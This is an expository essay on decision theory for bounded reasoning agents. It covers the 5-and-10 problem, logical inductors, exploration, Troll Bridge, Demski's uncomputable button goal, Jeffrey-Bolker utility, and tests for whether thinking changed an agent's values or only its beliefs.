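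An agent that chooses by conditional expectation can also treat what an action indicates as something the action causes. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent may be about to lose $150 million in a scandal. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, asks it for $100 million. The researcher sends this request only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the request has arrived, paying indicates that there is no scandal and the agent loses only $100 million, while refusing indicates that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An agent that compares conditional expectations therefore pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that counts only what its action causes refuses. Two agents with the same utility function and the same information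 can thus choose differently because they evaluate their options by different methods.

### Making the agent try other actions

The obvious repair is to make the agent sometimes take the action it thinks is worse. In the version Garrabrant describes, if the agent's credence that it will take an action falls below some small number ε, it takes that action. So if it becomes too sure that it won't take 10, it takes 10. The contracts on 10 then pay out, the rich trader loses money, and the agent ends up taking 10 in all but a fraction ε of its choices.

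This solves the 5-and-10 problem, but an agent that tries everything will eventually try something disastrous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of pressing a button that destroys the world. It recommends exploring only when the expected value of what the agent would learn justifies the risk. That is more sensible, but an agent already confident that 10 is worthless will see little to gain by trying it, so it may never explore in the case where exploration is most needed. According to the post, a proof that such an agent learns will therefore probably need further assumptions, such as that the agent believes its environment contains no traps.

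Garrabrant considers a different defect more serious, which is that taking an action as an experiment may not have the same results as taking it for its own sake. He changes the utility to

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000

where A is the number the agent takes and P(A = 5) is its credence, just before choosing, that it will take 5. An agent that reliably takes 5 gets about 105/1000, and one that reliably takes 10 gets about 10/1000. The exploring agent still learns to take 10. While it expects to take 5, its rare experiments with 10 bring about 110/1000, which looks like an improvement. Once it has switched and expects to take 10, its rare experiments with 5 bring only about 5/1000, which looks worse. The experiments never reveal what it would be like to be an agent that everyone expects to take 5.

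### Beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take

Other proposals try to improve the beliefs directly. In the comments, Eisenstat suggests requiring the market to give probability 1 to whatever the agent has already proved, and to respect simple logical relations between sentences. The agent can easily prove that if it takes 10, its utility is 1, and then no trader, however rich, can hold the price of U given 10 at 0. But Eisenstat adds that the 5-and-10 problem was only an illustration. Researchers wanted logical inductors for problems where the agent cannot prove what each action would cause and has to generalise from experience, and the repair does not help with those.

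Respecting proofs can even do harm, as the Troll Bridge puzzle shows. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, 0 if it stays where it is, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge. The troll will do this if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent. Presumably the logic is consistent, so the agent could cross safely. But suppose it had a proof that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge and the agent would get −10. So if the claim that crossing leads to −10 is provable, it is true. The agent's logic can prove this, and by a theorem of Martin Löb, a system that can prove that a claim is true if provable can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing is bad and stays where it is.

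*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes separating two estimates that the agent has so far treated as one. The conditional expectation of U given an action would still respect every proof. The agent would choose by a separately learned "counterfactual" expectation, its estimate of what would happen if it acted. In real situations the two should agree, since the post argues that a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the difference. But if we suppose that crossing provably leads to −10, they could differ. The agent might then cross even though its conditional expectation respects the proof, and the argument for staying put would fail at that step. This looks like the right place to break the argument, but the post acknowledges that its author has not yet constructed such an agent, and it is not clear what would make the two estimates agree when they should.

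*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, by Benson-Tilsen, describes a procedure in which each trader receives a possible action as an input and predicts what would happen if the agent took it. This gives the agent a separate set of credences for each action. After the agent acts, the market scores the traders on their predictions for the action it took. The predictions for other actions still go untested, so a trader could be accurate about 5 and wildly wrong about 10 without penalty. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this and offers the scheme as a baseline.

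### Rewarding hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid beliefs about untaken actions altogether. Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each round it picks an option, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It draws on a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and "promise" a reward for following the recommendation. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

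- Its estimates must not be higher than its actual rewards on average, in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and in those tests the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis always recommends taking 10 and promises a reward of 1. The agent gets that reward whenever it tests the hypothesis, so it can't keep estimating less than 1 forever. Since the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average, its average reward must approach 1, which requires taking 10 almost all the time. The same argument proves a general theorem that if some option in every round guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and the guarantee, the agent will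 in the long run do at least that well on average.

The agent can meet the two conditions by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis starts with no money and receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for the i-th hypothesis on the list. It bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward.

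Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The first recommends 5 and promises 0.5, the second recommends 10 and promises 1, and the first wins any tie. The first wins rounds 1 to 4. By then the second has saved (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or about 0.52, so it outbids 0.5 in round 5. The agent takes 10 and the second hypothesis collects 1. It now has enough to bid its full promise of 1, and it wins every later round.

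The rich trader's trick doesn't work here, because a hypothesis can only make promises about the option it recommends and so can't lower the agent's opinion of 10. To keep the agent on 5, it would have to match a bid of 1 and lose 0.5 in every round it won, which would eventually exhaust any fortune.

The theory also covers rewards that depend on difficult calculations. Suppose the agent faces a long series of boxes like Lipman's, each depending on a more remote digit, and cannot predict the digits better than chance. Count $200 as a reward of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem on rewards that only look random then implies that the agent will learn to earn an average of at least 0.9 a round, which is what it would earn by always taking the box. The agent does not have to start with a credence of 0.9.

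The boundedly rational agent can also handle an option that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses the alternative, and 0 if it doesn't. The alternative always gives 0.5. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option runs into a contradiction, because knowing which option it will take makes the other one better. The boundedly rational agent learns from experience that the first option gives 0 whenever it takes it, so it chooses the alternative.

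This is the most complete of the repairs described here because it comes with a construction and proofs. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent may make any number of bad choices before then. The agent considers only the reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. It also needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different one, promise a reward of 1 and never be tested. The theory also doesn't remove the danger of experiments. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects, so it will press the disastrous button if one of them promises a high enough reward for doing so.

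Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would also make the agent's beliefs coherent in the way a logical inductor's are. They conjecture that one of their agents could be built on a logical inductor combined with randomised choices. However, they are reluctant to require randomness for rationality, because an agent might have no source of randomness that its environment cannot predict.

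The theory is also limited for an agent whose goal is a formula, because the agent learns from rewards that arrive after each choice. Someone or something must therefore calculate U for that choice and report it. In the box example, the agent can open the box to find out the value. But if calculating U would take longer than the agent will exist, no reward arrives, and the agent cannot check any hypothesis's promises.

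## Handling goals that no calculation settles

Some goals have a definite value that no calculation is guaranteed to find. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) describes an agent with a button that it may press on any day. The agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. It loses nothing by waiting one more day, since it can still press the button tomorrow, but if it waits every day, it gets −10.

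### Why no program can evaluate the button goal

An endless string of digits can represent the history of the world, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A utility function is computable if some program can take any history and any margin of error, however small, and print a number within that margin of the history's utility after finitely many steps.

A program for the button goal could read the digits until it finds a 1 and then print 10, but it would never stop on the history that consists only of zeros, whose utility is −10. Suppose another program does print a number within 1 of −10 for this history. It must have stopped after reading finitely many digits, say the first 1,000. Given a history with 1,000 zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, but the utility of that history is 10. So no program can print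 a number within 1 of the utility for every history.

The same reasoning applies to every computable goal. If a program stops after reading n digits, it prints the same number for all histories that begin with those digits, so their utilities must be close. A computable utility function must therefore be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. A goal that gives a utility of 10/2 for a press on day 1, 10/4 on day 2, 10/8 on day 3 and so on is continuous, because after 20 days without a press, nothing that happens later can add more than 0.00001. The button goal is not continuous, because two histories can agree for a million days and still differ in utility by 20.

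A program can at least guess the answer by printing −10 every day until the first press and 10 from then on. In every history it changes its guess at most once and settles on the right answer, but nobody who sees it print −10 can tell whether that guess is final. A goal that some program can approach in this way is limit-computable.

An agent has to use its utility function, but that doesn't mean the function must be computable. The agent in front of the box chose sensibly without calculating the digit, because an estimate was enough. In the discussion under the essay, Demski acknowledges a better argument for requiring computability, based on how agents learn. The Go program AlphaGo can learn rough values for unfinished positions because it can score finished games. But an agent that has not yet pressed the button never reaches a finished history that it could score.

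### When the axioms leave the value open

Suppose the button is controlled by a program that searches for a contradiction in the agent's axioms and presses the button if it finds one. Presumably it never will. But Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, so the agent can never prove that the button will stay unpressed. If the axioms are sound, the agent cannot prove the opposite either, so the axioms leave the goal's value undecided even though it is −10.

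A logical inductor's credence in an undecidable sentence converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. *What are universal inductors again* describes a construction that helps to explain where this number comes from. The construction uses a market in endless strings of 0s and 1s, in which each digit stands for a sentence and a 1 means that the sentence is true. Whenever someone proves a theorem, the market conditions on the matching digit being 1, and the prices of the other digits serve as credences in the other sentences. A proof eventually fixes the price of any provable sentence, whatever the market was like at the start. An undecidable sentence has no proof to fix its price, so the price can depend permanently on which traders the market began with and how much money they had.

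Two logical inductors can therefore settle on different credences. Suppose two agents have the same goal, but their credences that the program will press the button settle at 0.7 and 0.2. Each can keep the goal or exchange it for a guaranteed utility of 0. The first agent values the goal at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 and keeps it. The second values it at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 and accepts the exchange. If the two agents disagreed about the digit in the box example, more calculation would resolve their disagreement, but it will never resolve this one. Even in the limit, the formula alone does not determine an agent's valuations or its ranking.

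However, some mixtures of two logical inductors' limits are not the limit of any logical inductor. A comment under *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that there are only countably many logical inductors, but uncountably many proportions in which two different limits could be mixed.

The two agents arguably differ only in their beliefs, since both want the button pressed equally strongly. The second agent's beliefs are also nearer the truth. If the program ever pressed the button, running it for long enough would prove this, so if the axioms leave the question undecided, the program never presses it. A designer could let the agent follow this argument by adding the consistency of the original axioms as a new axiom. But the larger set of axioms leaves other sentences undecided, including the statement of its own consistency. To fix what the agent will prefer, the designer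 must therefore choose its axioms and its logical inductor as well as its goal.

### Values for propositions instead of worlds

Demski uses the button to argue against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, the possibilities an agent considers are complete physical descriptions of the universe, and its preferences come from a computable utility function that gives each description a number. An agent that cares about beauty would then need a utility function that can find beauty in a list of particle positions, and the button goal would not be legitimate.

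Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. On this view, tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from its experience. Its beliefs and values attach to events, such as "I press the button someday", and it doesn't need a list of complete worlds. Demski later separated three claims that the essay had combined. The first is that beliefs can attach directly to events, and the second is that values can too. The third is that once values do, it is less strange if the function on complete worlds that would justify them is uncomputable.

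The mathematics comes from Jeffrey's theory, for which Bolker supplied the axioms. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, explains why Jeffrey gave up Savage's division between states and outcomes. Rain is a state of the world for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances. Jeffrey therefore treated both states and outcomes as propositions and gave every proposition a probability and a value.

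The central rule concerns two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true. The value of "X or Y" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the rule with a swim. Suppose the swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with cramp, and the chance of cramp is 0.1. The swim is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But the −20 is itself an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. Bolker assumed that every proposition divides further in this way, so the value of every proposition depends on the agent's credences as well as its wants. The theory has no equivalent of Savage's outcomes, whose value is independent of the agent's credences.

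Bolker's axioms apply to the agent's ranking of all propositions except the impossible one. The ranking must be complete, free of circles and continuous in a technical sense. Two further axioms do most of the work:

- **Averaging.** If X and Y cannot both be true and the agent prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" ranks between them. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it is also indifferent between each of them and "X or Y".
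- **Impartiality.** Suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and neither can be true together with the other or with a third proposition Z, which the agent ranks higher or lower. It will be indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z" exactly when X and Y are equally probable, since then Z pulls both averages equally far. The axiom requires this test of equal probability to give the same answer for every such Z.

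Broome admits that the reason for accepting impartiality already assumes something like expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to establish. He finds the same weakness in one of Savage's axioms.

If a ranking satisfies the axioms, Bolker's theorem guarantees that some probability function and value function obey the averaging rule and reproduce the ranking. The values are conditional expectations, so the theory has the same difficulty as in the scandal example, where paying the researcher was a sign of good news but did not cause it. Broome thinks this may be a serious objection to the theory as a guide to decisions, but not to it as an account of how good it would be for a proposition to be true.

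Demski shows how the button agent can keep its values up to date in this framework. Suppose it starts with credence 1/4 that it will press the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a press, its credence that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and its expected value to about −3.3. After two days the credence is 1/5 and the expected value −6, and after ten days they are 1/1025 and about −9.98. Each update takes only simple arithmetic, and the agent never has to evaluate an endless history. It also has a good reason to press at once, because pressing is worth 10 for certain.

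### One ranking, many pairs of beliefs and values

In this framework, many pairs of probabilities and utilities usually fit the same ranking, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent's utilities have stayed fixed.

Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true. One description of the agent gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each and values of 1 and −1. Another gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 2/3 and −2. Dividing A and B each into two equally probable halves, with the same value as the whole, gives more propositions to compare.

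| Proposition | Probability, first description | Value, first description | Probability, second description | Value, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| A or half of B | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of A or B | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

In the fourth row, the proposition is that either B or the chosen half of A is true. Both descriptions rank the five propositions in the same order, and would do the same for any others built from parts of A and B. The first agent is unsure which of A and B is true and finds B as bad as A is good. The second is fairly confident of A but finds B three times as bad as A is good. The rankings match because probability times value is the same in both descriptions. For A it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 × 2/3, and for B it is 0.5 × (−1) = 0.25 × (−2).

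Broome sets out Bolker's general result. Starting from any probabilities P and values U that fit a ranking, the others that fit it are

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d) and P′ = P × (cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

1. ad − bc is greater than 0, so the order of the values stays the same.
2. c × U(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is true in every case. This keeps the total probability at 1.
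3. c × U(X) + d is greater than 0 for every proposition X in the ranking, so every probability stays positive.

The example uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. If c is 0, d must be 1, the probabilities stay the same, and only the zero and unit of the value scale can change, as in Savage's theory. His theory allows fewer changes because its agent ranks many more options, including gambles that nobody could set up, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather.

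The probabilities are also unique if the values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. But the button goal's values lie between −10 and 10. A designer has good reason to put such limits on a goal, and they leave the agent's probabilities undetermined.

For the button goal this freedom is very large. Suppose thinking raises the agent's credence that it will ever press the button from 0.5 to 0.75. Every way of pressing it becomes 1.5 times as probable as before, and every way of never pressing it half as probable. If the values are still 10 and −10, the agent's ranking of propositions doesn't change at all. Three observers could then describe what happened as follows:

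- The agent's credence rose to 0.75, and its values stayed at 10 and −10.
- Nothing changed, and its credence is still 0.5.
- Its credence rose to 0.75, and its values changed to 6⅔ and −20.

All three descriptions fit all of the agent's preferences, both before and after the thinking. If a goal has more than two levels, a change of credence will often alter the ranking, but many descriptions still fit each ranking. In this framework, then, whether the agent's utility counts as fixed depends on which descriptions one chooses for the agent before and after the thinking. As with Lipman's lists of worlds, preferences alone cannot justify the choice.

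If an agent stores its probabilities and values separately, someone who can inspect them can see which have changed. Even then, the value of "I don't press the button today" may fall only because the agent has become less confident that it will press the button later.

### Kosoy's objections and Demski's answers

In a review of Demski's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of learning agents, agrees that tying an agent's values to a particular physics is a mistake, but thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full theory would have to specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and how the values it assigns them change when it observes something, and include a proof that such agents behave well. Kosoy also argues that giving up utility functions is unnecessary, since her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them.

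Demski relies on logical induction to fill the gap. The agent's expectation today should match what it expects, on average, to hold tomorrow, or bettors could exploit it. The button agent meets this requirement on the first day, since 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−3⅓) = 0. The requirement does restrict how values may change, but it doesn't fully account for learning, and Kosoy remained unconvinced.

Her second objection is that uncomputable goals are poorly motivated. Researchers don't yet understand agents with computable goals well, and she would rather study the simplest interesting case thoroughly before generalising. She added in the discussion that if a utility function isn't continuous, there may be no best way to pursue it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes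 a certain action on day t, and nothing if it never does. It should act at some point, but whichever day it picks, the next day would have been better. Demski's original button goal doesn't have this problem, because pressing at once is as good as anything the agent can do.

Demski replies that he wants a theory that covers every preference a rational agent could have, so that it doesn't exclude any that people actually hold. Where no policy is best, he would look for a limit on how much an agent loses through its mistakes. He also suggests that human values may be whatever people would conclude after unlimited philosophical reflection. Such values would be limit-computable, like the button goal, and he sees no reason to assume that the reflection would ever finish and produce a computable function. Kosoy gives less weight to arguments from human nature. She can easily imagine that human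 values are more or less fixed and that philosophical deliberation is just a show people put on for strategic reasons.

The third objection is the most damaging because it concerns the advantage the framework was supposed to have. In Demski's example, the utility function is uncomputable but the expectations are easy to calculate. Kosoy keeps the goal but changes the beliefs. Someone picks a program at random by tossing a coin for each of its digits, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can calculate how likely this is for any particular day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can calculate that number to arbitrary accuracy. By adding up the daily probabilities, the agent gets better and better lower bounds, but it can't tell how much the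 remaining days will add, so it can't compute the value of its prospects.

Demski discusses a possible way out with another commenter. The usual theory of probability requires the probability that the button is ever pressed to equal the sum of the probabilities for the separate days, even though there are infinitely many days. Demski would drop this requirement, because no agent can enforce it by checking finitely many beliefs. An agent that knows the sum is below 0.8 could then adopt 0.8 as its credence that the button will ever be pressed, and update from there by ordinary arithmetic. The drawback is that some of its credence goes to a press that happens on no particular day. It is also unclear whether Bolker's theorem would cover such an agent, because Broome's presentation of the theorem assumes an algebra with infinitely long "or" propositions and a continuity condition.

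Logical induction offers another solution because it gives the agent an estimate at every stage, even if the exact expectation is uncomputable. But Demski concedes that such an agent might put off pressing the button forever if waiting had a real benefit. For example, suppose pressing it now is worth 5, pressing it after a certain program halts is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. If the agent's credence that the program will halt is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so it waits. Now suppose the program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this. The agent's credence may then stay above 0.75 forever, in which case it never presses the button.

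The agent can check and correct any belief that the program will halt by a particular day, but no observation can contradict its belief that the program will halt someday. The agent gets the worst result even though it is perfectly coherent and has a clear goal. Demski regards this as an unsolved problem, which might be addressed by having people tell the agent when it has waited too long.

Kosoy has the stronger case about what has been shown, because she asked for a rigorous theorem that agents based on logical induction can handle goals like the button, and Demski did not have one. He expects a broader theory to eventually combine the strengths of both approaches. The objections do not refute his more modest claim that an agent can have and act on a goal it cannot evaluate. The agent in the last example acts on such a goal at every step, though badly.

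### Hypotheses that predict only part of a history

A utility function on complete histories raises a further problem if some of the agent's hypotheses don't predict complete histories. Wyeth and Hutter study this problem for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI predicts its observations by combining a vast range of hypotheses expressed as programs, with more weight on simpler ones. Some of these programs make a few predictions and then run forever without making any more. No algorithm can find and remove all of them, so the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1.

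Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The designer must then say how good it is for a history to end early. Wyeth and Hutter find ignorance an equally natural interpretation, in which the history continues but the hypothesis gives no information about how. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations and values its policy by the worst of them, a calculation called a Choquet integral.

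The choice of interpretation can reverse an agent's ranking. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Rewards at the first step count for 1/2, at the second for 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If silence means death, always taking action 2 is worth only

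2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

If silence means ignorance, the worst possible continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step, because 1 is the smallest reward in this example. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The agent's hypothesis and the rewards it cares about are the same under both interpretations, so a designer who wants to settle what the agent will prefer must also decide how it should interpret silence. The two interpretations agree if the rewards are never negative and include 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, as death does.

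The ignorance interpretation also makes the agent's expected utility easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the expected utility of the best policy from below. The program prints rising estimates that approach the true value, though nobody can tell how close the latest one is. This works because a hypothesis that has made no prediction so far may still make one later. When it does, some probability moves from the worst continuation to one that is at least as good, so the estimate never falls. If a missing prediction is instead treated as death and rewards can be negative, discovering that a history continues may lower the estimate, and the proof no longer works.

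Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance is not in itself a reason to assume the worst, and that their theorem doesn't directly improve on existing approximations to AIXI. The more important limit for the button goal is that their proof that a best policy exists requires continuity. Changing the button's payoffs to 20 and 0 makes the goal easy to approximate from below, since a program can print 0 until the first press and 20 afterwards, but the goal is still not continuous, so the theorem does not apply to it. Wyeth and Hutter leave utility functions that are harder to compute for later work.

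## Testing whether thinking changed a preference or only a belief

If an agent ranks its options differently after thinking, its choices alone may not show why, because several combinations of credences and utilities can fit the same ranking. An assessor who can also question the agent or read its records can compare its conditional values before and after the thinking, check whether it could have predicted which way its valuation would move, and ask whether it would have agreed in advance to the thinking. Each test can miss a change of values that another would reveal, and each sometimes indicates a change when there was none.

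### Comparing conditional values

A conditional value is the value an agent gives an option on the supposition that a stated claim is true. The agent in front of Lipman's box values it at 200 on the supposition that it holds $200, and at 0 on the supposition that it is empty. Its valuation of the box is the average of these conditional values, weighted by its credences:

V(box) = P($200) × V(box given $200) + P(empty) × V(box given empty)

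The valuation can therefore change only if the credences change or the conditional values do. To find out which, the assessor follows four steps:

1. Before the agent thinks, list some claims of which exactly one is true, and record the agent's credence in each and the option's value given each.
2. Record the same numbers afterwards.
3. Combine the new credences with the old conditional values. The result is what the option would now be worth if only the agent's beliefs had changed.
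4. Compare this with the agent's actual new valuation. Any difference comes from the conditional values.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the assessor also needs two outcomes as fixed reference points. Here $0 always has utility 0 and $100 always has utility 100.

Suppose the agent does part of the calculation, then values the box at 90 instead of 180 and chooses the $100. Its credence that the box holds $200 has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, which by itself would lower the box's value to 0.6 × 200 = 120. The remaining drop of 30 comes from the agent now valuing $200 at 150. The change in belief alone doesn't explain the choice, because the agent would still have taken the box if it valued it at 120.

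| Value of the box | $200 worth 200 | $200 worth 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.9 | 180 | 135 |
| Credence 0.6 | 120 | 90 |

The lower value the agent now places on $200 doesn't explain the choice alone either, since with the old credence the box would be worth 135. The agent switches only because both the credence and the value fell. How much of the drop in the box's worth is due to each depends on the order of the calculation. An assessor who changes the credence first attributes 60 to belief and 30 to value, while one who changes the value first attributes 45 to each. The split is partly a convention, but in either order something other than the agent's credences has changed.

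The assessor can measure how much the agent values $200 by offering it a choice between $100 and a known chance of $200. If the agent values $200 at 200, it will be indifferent when the chance is 1/2. If it values $200 at 150, it will be indifferent when the chance is 2/3. The lottery should depend on something unrelated to the calculation, such as a die.

This method cannot measure some conditional values. A mathematician may hope that a conjecture is true, but nobody can offer its truth as a lottery prize. Once she has refuted the conjecture, her credence in it is 0, so calculating her expectation conditional on its truth would require dividing by zero. The assessor then has to rely on her earlier statements or on any record of how she arrived at her valuations.

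### When conditional values change without a change of goal

Bradley gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. The decision involves more than money, because the value of the same income may depend on their health. It may be worth more when they are sick, because they have to pay for services they now need, or less, because they can no longer enjoy what it buys.

A dependence like this could account for all of the unexplained 30. Suppose the agent would spend its first $100 on food, which it values equally in good and poor health, and its second $100 on a walking holiday. The agent values $200 at 220 in good health and 120 in poor health. Its credence in poor health starts at 0.2, so $200 is worth 0.8 × 220 + 0.2 × 120 = 200. While working on the digit, the agent also thinks through some old medical results, and its credence in poor health rises to 0.7. Now $200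 is worth 0.3 × 220 + 0.7 × 120 = 150, although the agent cares about food and holidays exactly as it did before.

The remedy is a finer list of claims, such as "the box holds $200 and I am in good health". With this list, the conditional values are 220 and 120 before and after, and the new credences explain the entire fall to 90. But Bradley warns that people can rarely describe outcomes finely enough. In the insurance case, they would have to specify the support they could expect from friends and family, the public services available and their own state of mind. So an unexplained difference may mean that the agent's utilities have changed or that the list left something out.

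Another kind of false alarm comes from the way the agent learned something. Conditionalization leaves all the agent's credences conditional on what it learned unchanged. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that some learning rightly changes these conditional credences. In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and there is a bet on all three landing heads. Suppose the bet is a ticket that pays $120 if all three do. Its owner then learns that Al's coin or Betty's, or both, landed heads.

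Beforehand, the owner's credence in this news was 3/4 and their credence in three heads was 1/8. Conditionalization gives three heads a credence of 1/8 ÷ 3/4 = 1/6, which makes the ticket worth $20. That is correct if both coins landed behind a curtain and someone held up a sign saying that they were not both tails. Suppose instead that the owner sees one of the two coins land heads, but can't tell whose it is, while the other lands out of sight. The hidden coin and Cleo's each have a 1/2 chance of heads, so the credence in three heads is now 1/4 and the ticket is worth $30.

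An assessor who had recorded the ticket's value given the news as $20 would see it rise to $30. Only the owner's credences have changed, but the assessor might conclude that the owner had grown fonder of money. Yablo's explanation is that the news can be true in different ways, through Al's coin, Betty's or both, and that how someone learns it can affect how probable each of these is.

Calculation can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has a ticket that pays $190 if two remote digits of pi are both 7, and a program reports that at least one of them is. If the program checked both digits, the agent's credence that both are 7 should be 1/19, so the ticket is worth $10. If the program calculated only one digit and found a 7, the credence should be 1/10, so the ticket is worth $19.

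A defender of conditionalization would reply that the agent learned more than the bare report. In the coin example, the owner also learned that they saw a coin land heads, and conditionalizing on this fuller description gives the right answer. Yablo grants that there is nothing definitively wrong with this, but objects that people may register the extra details without being aware of them, and that someone who already knows the right answer can almost always find a description of the evidence that yields it. The reply is mathematically sound, but an assessor can use it only if they know how the agent got its information, so they should record the method of a calculation as well as its result.

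### Checking whether the agent could predict the change

An agent that expects only to learn cannot expect its valuation to rise on average, or to fall. If E stands for each possible result of the thinking, the averaging formula gives

V(a) = Σ P(E) × V(a given E)

for any option a. An agent that conditionalizes and keeps its utilities will value a at V(a given E) once it has learned E. The right-hand side is therefore its expected later valuation, and the left-hand side is its present one.

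To apply this test, the assessor asks the agent, before it thinks, which results are possible, how likely each one is, and how much it expects to value the option afterwards. If the agent will calculate the digit fully, its expected later valuation is 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $0 = $180, the same as its present valuation. For the partial calculation, suppose the agent's credence that the box holds $200 has a 1/4 chance of falling to 0.6 and a 3/4 chance of rising to 1. Its expected later valuation is again 1/4 × $120 + 3/4 × $200 = $180.

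Suppose the agent also foresees that, whatever the result, it will end up valuing $200 at only 150. Its expected later valuation of the box is 1/4 × 90 + 3/4 × 150 = 135. If the agent has reason to think the box is worth 135, it should value it at 135 already. Otherwise, something other than learning will bring its valuation down.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes two people who can foresee changes of this kind. Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires. He would like to, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. The other person has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes they will be very confident that they are floating in outer space, but this gives them no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew first considers the rule that people should match their present credences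 to the ones they expect to have later only if those later credences will be rational and will develop in a rational way.

An agent can pass this test even if it expects its valuation to change a great deal. Effie is 20 and doesn't mind whether she joins the army. She knows that at 30 she will feel strongly about an army career, but thinks it equally likely that she will be for it or against it. Pettigrew considers a view on which a person's values are estimates of how good things objectively are. Suppose life as a soldier is objectively worth either 9 or 1. Effie has credence 0.5 in each, so she values enlisting at 5. At 30 she will have credence 0.9 in one figure and 0.1 in the other, so she will value enlisting at either 8.2 or 1.8, which average to her current value of 5.

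Pettigrew proves that this equality holds for every option if the person's present credences equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, and if they treat the state of the world as independent of which things are valuable. An agent whose goal is a formula it has yet to evaluate is in a similar position to Effie, since it can expect its estimates to change a lot without expecting them to move in a particular direction.

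But the arithmetic would be the same if Effie's tastes changed at random. An agent that had an equal chance of coming to value $200 at 250 or at 150 would expect to value it at 200 on average. It would pass the test whichever change occurred, even though its utilities had changed. The assessor would have to compare the agent's conditional values to detect the change.

### Predictable changes that are harmless

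A limited reasoner may also fail the prediction test without any change in what it wants. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone analyses data about a possible stock market crash, and the data justify any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. The person starts at 0.45 and knows that over the next two hours they will drift up to 0.46 without learning anything new. The value they place on a ticket that pays $100 if the market crashes will rise from $45 to $46. Pettigrew thinks such a person may be perfectly rational, so he rejects even the version of the rule that covers only rational later credences.

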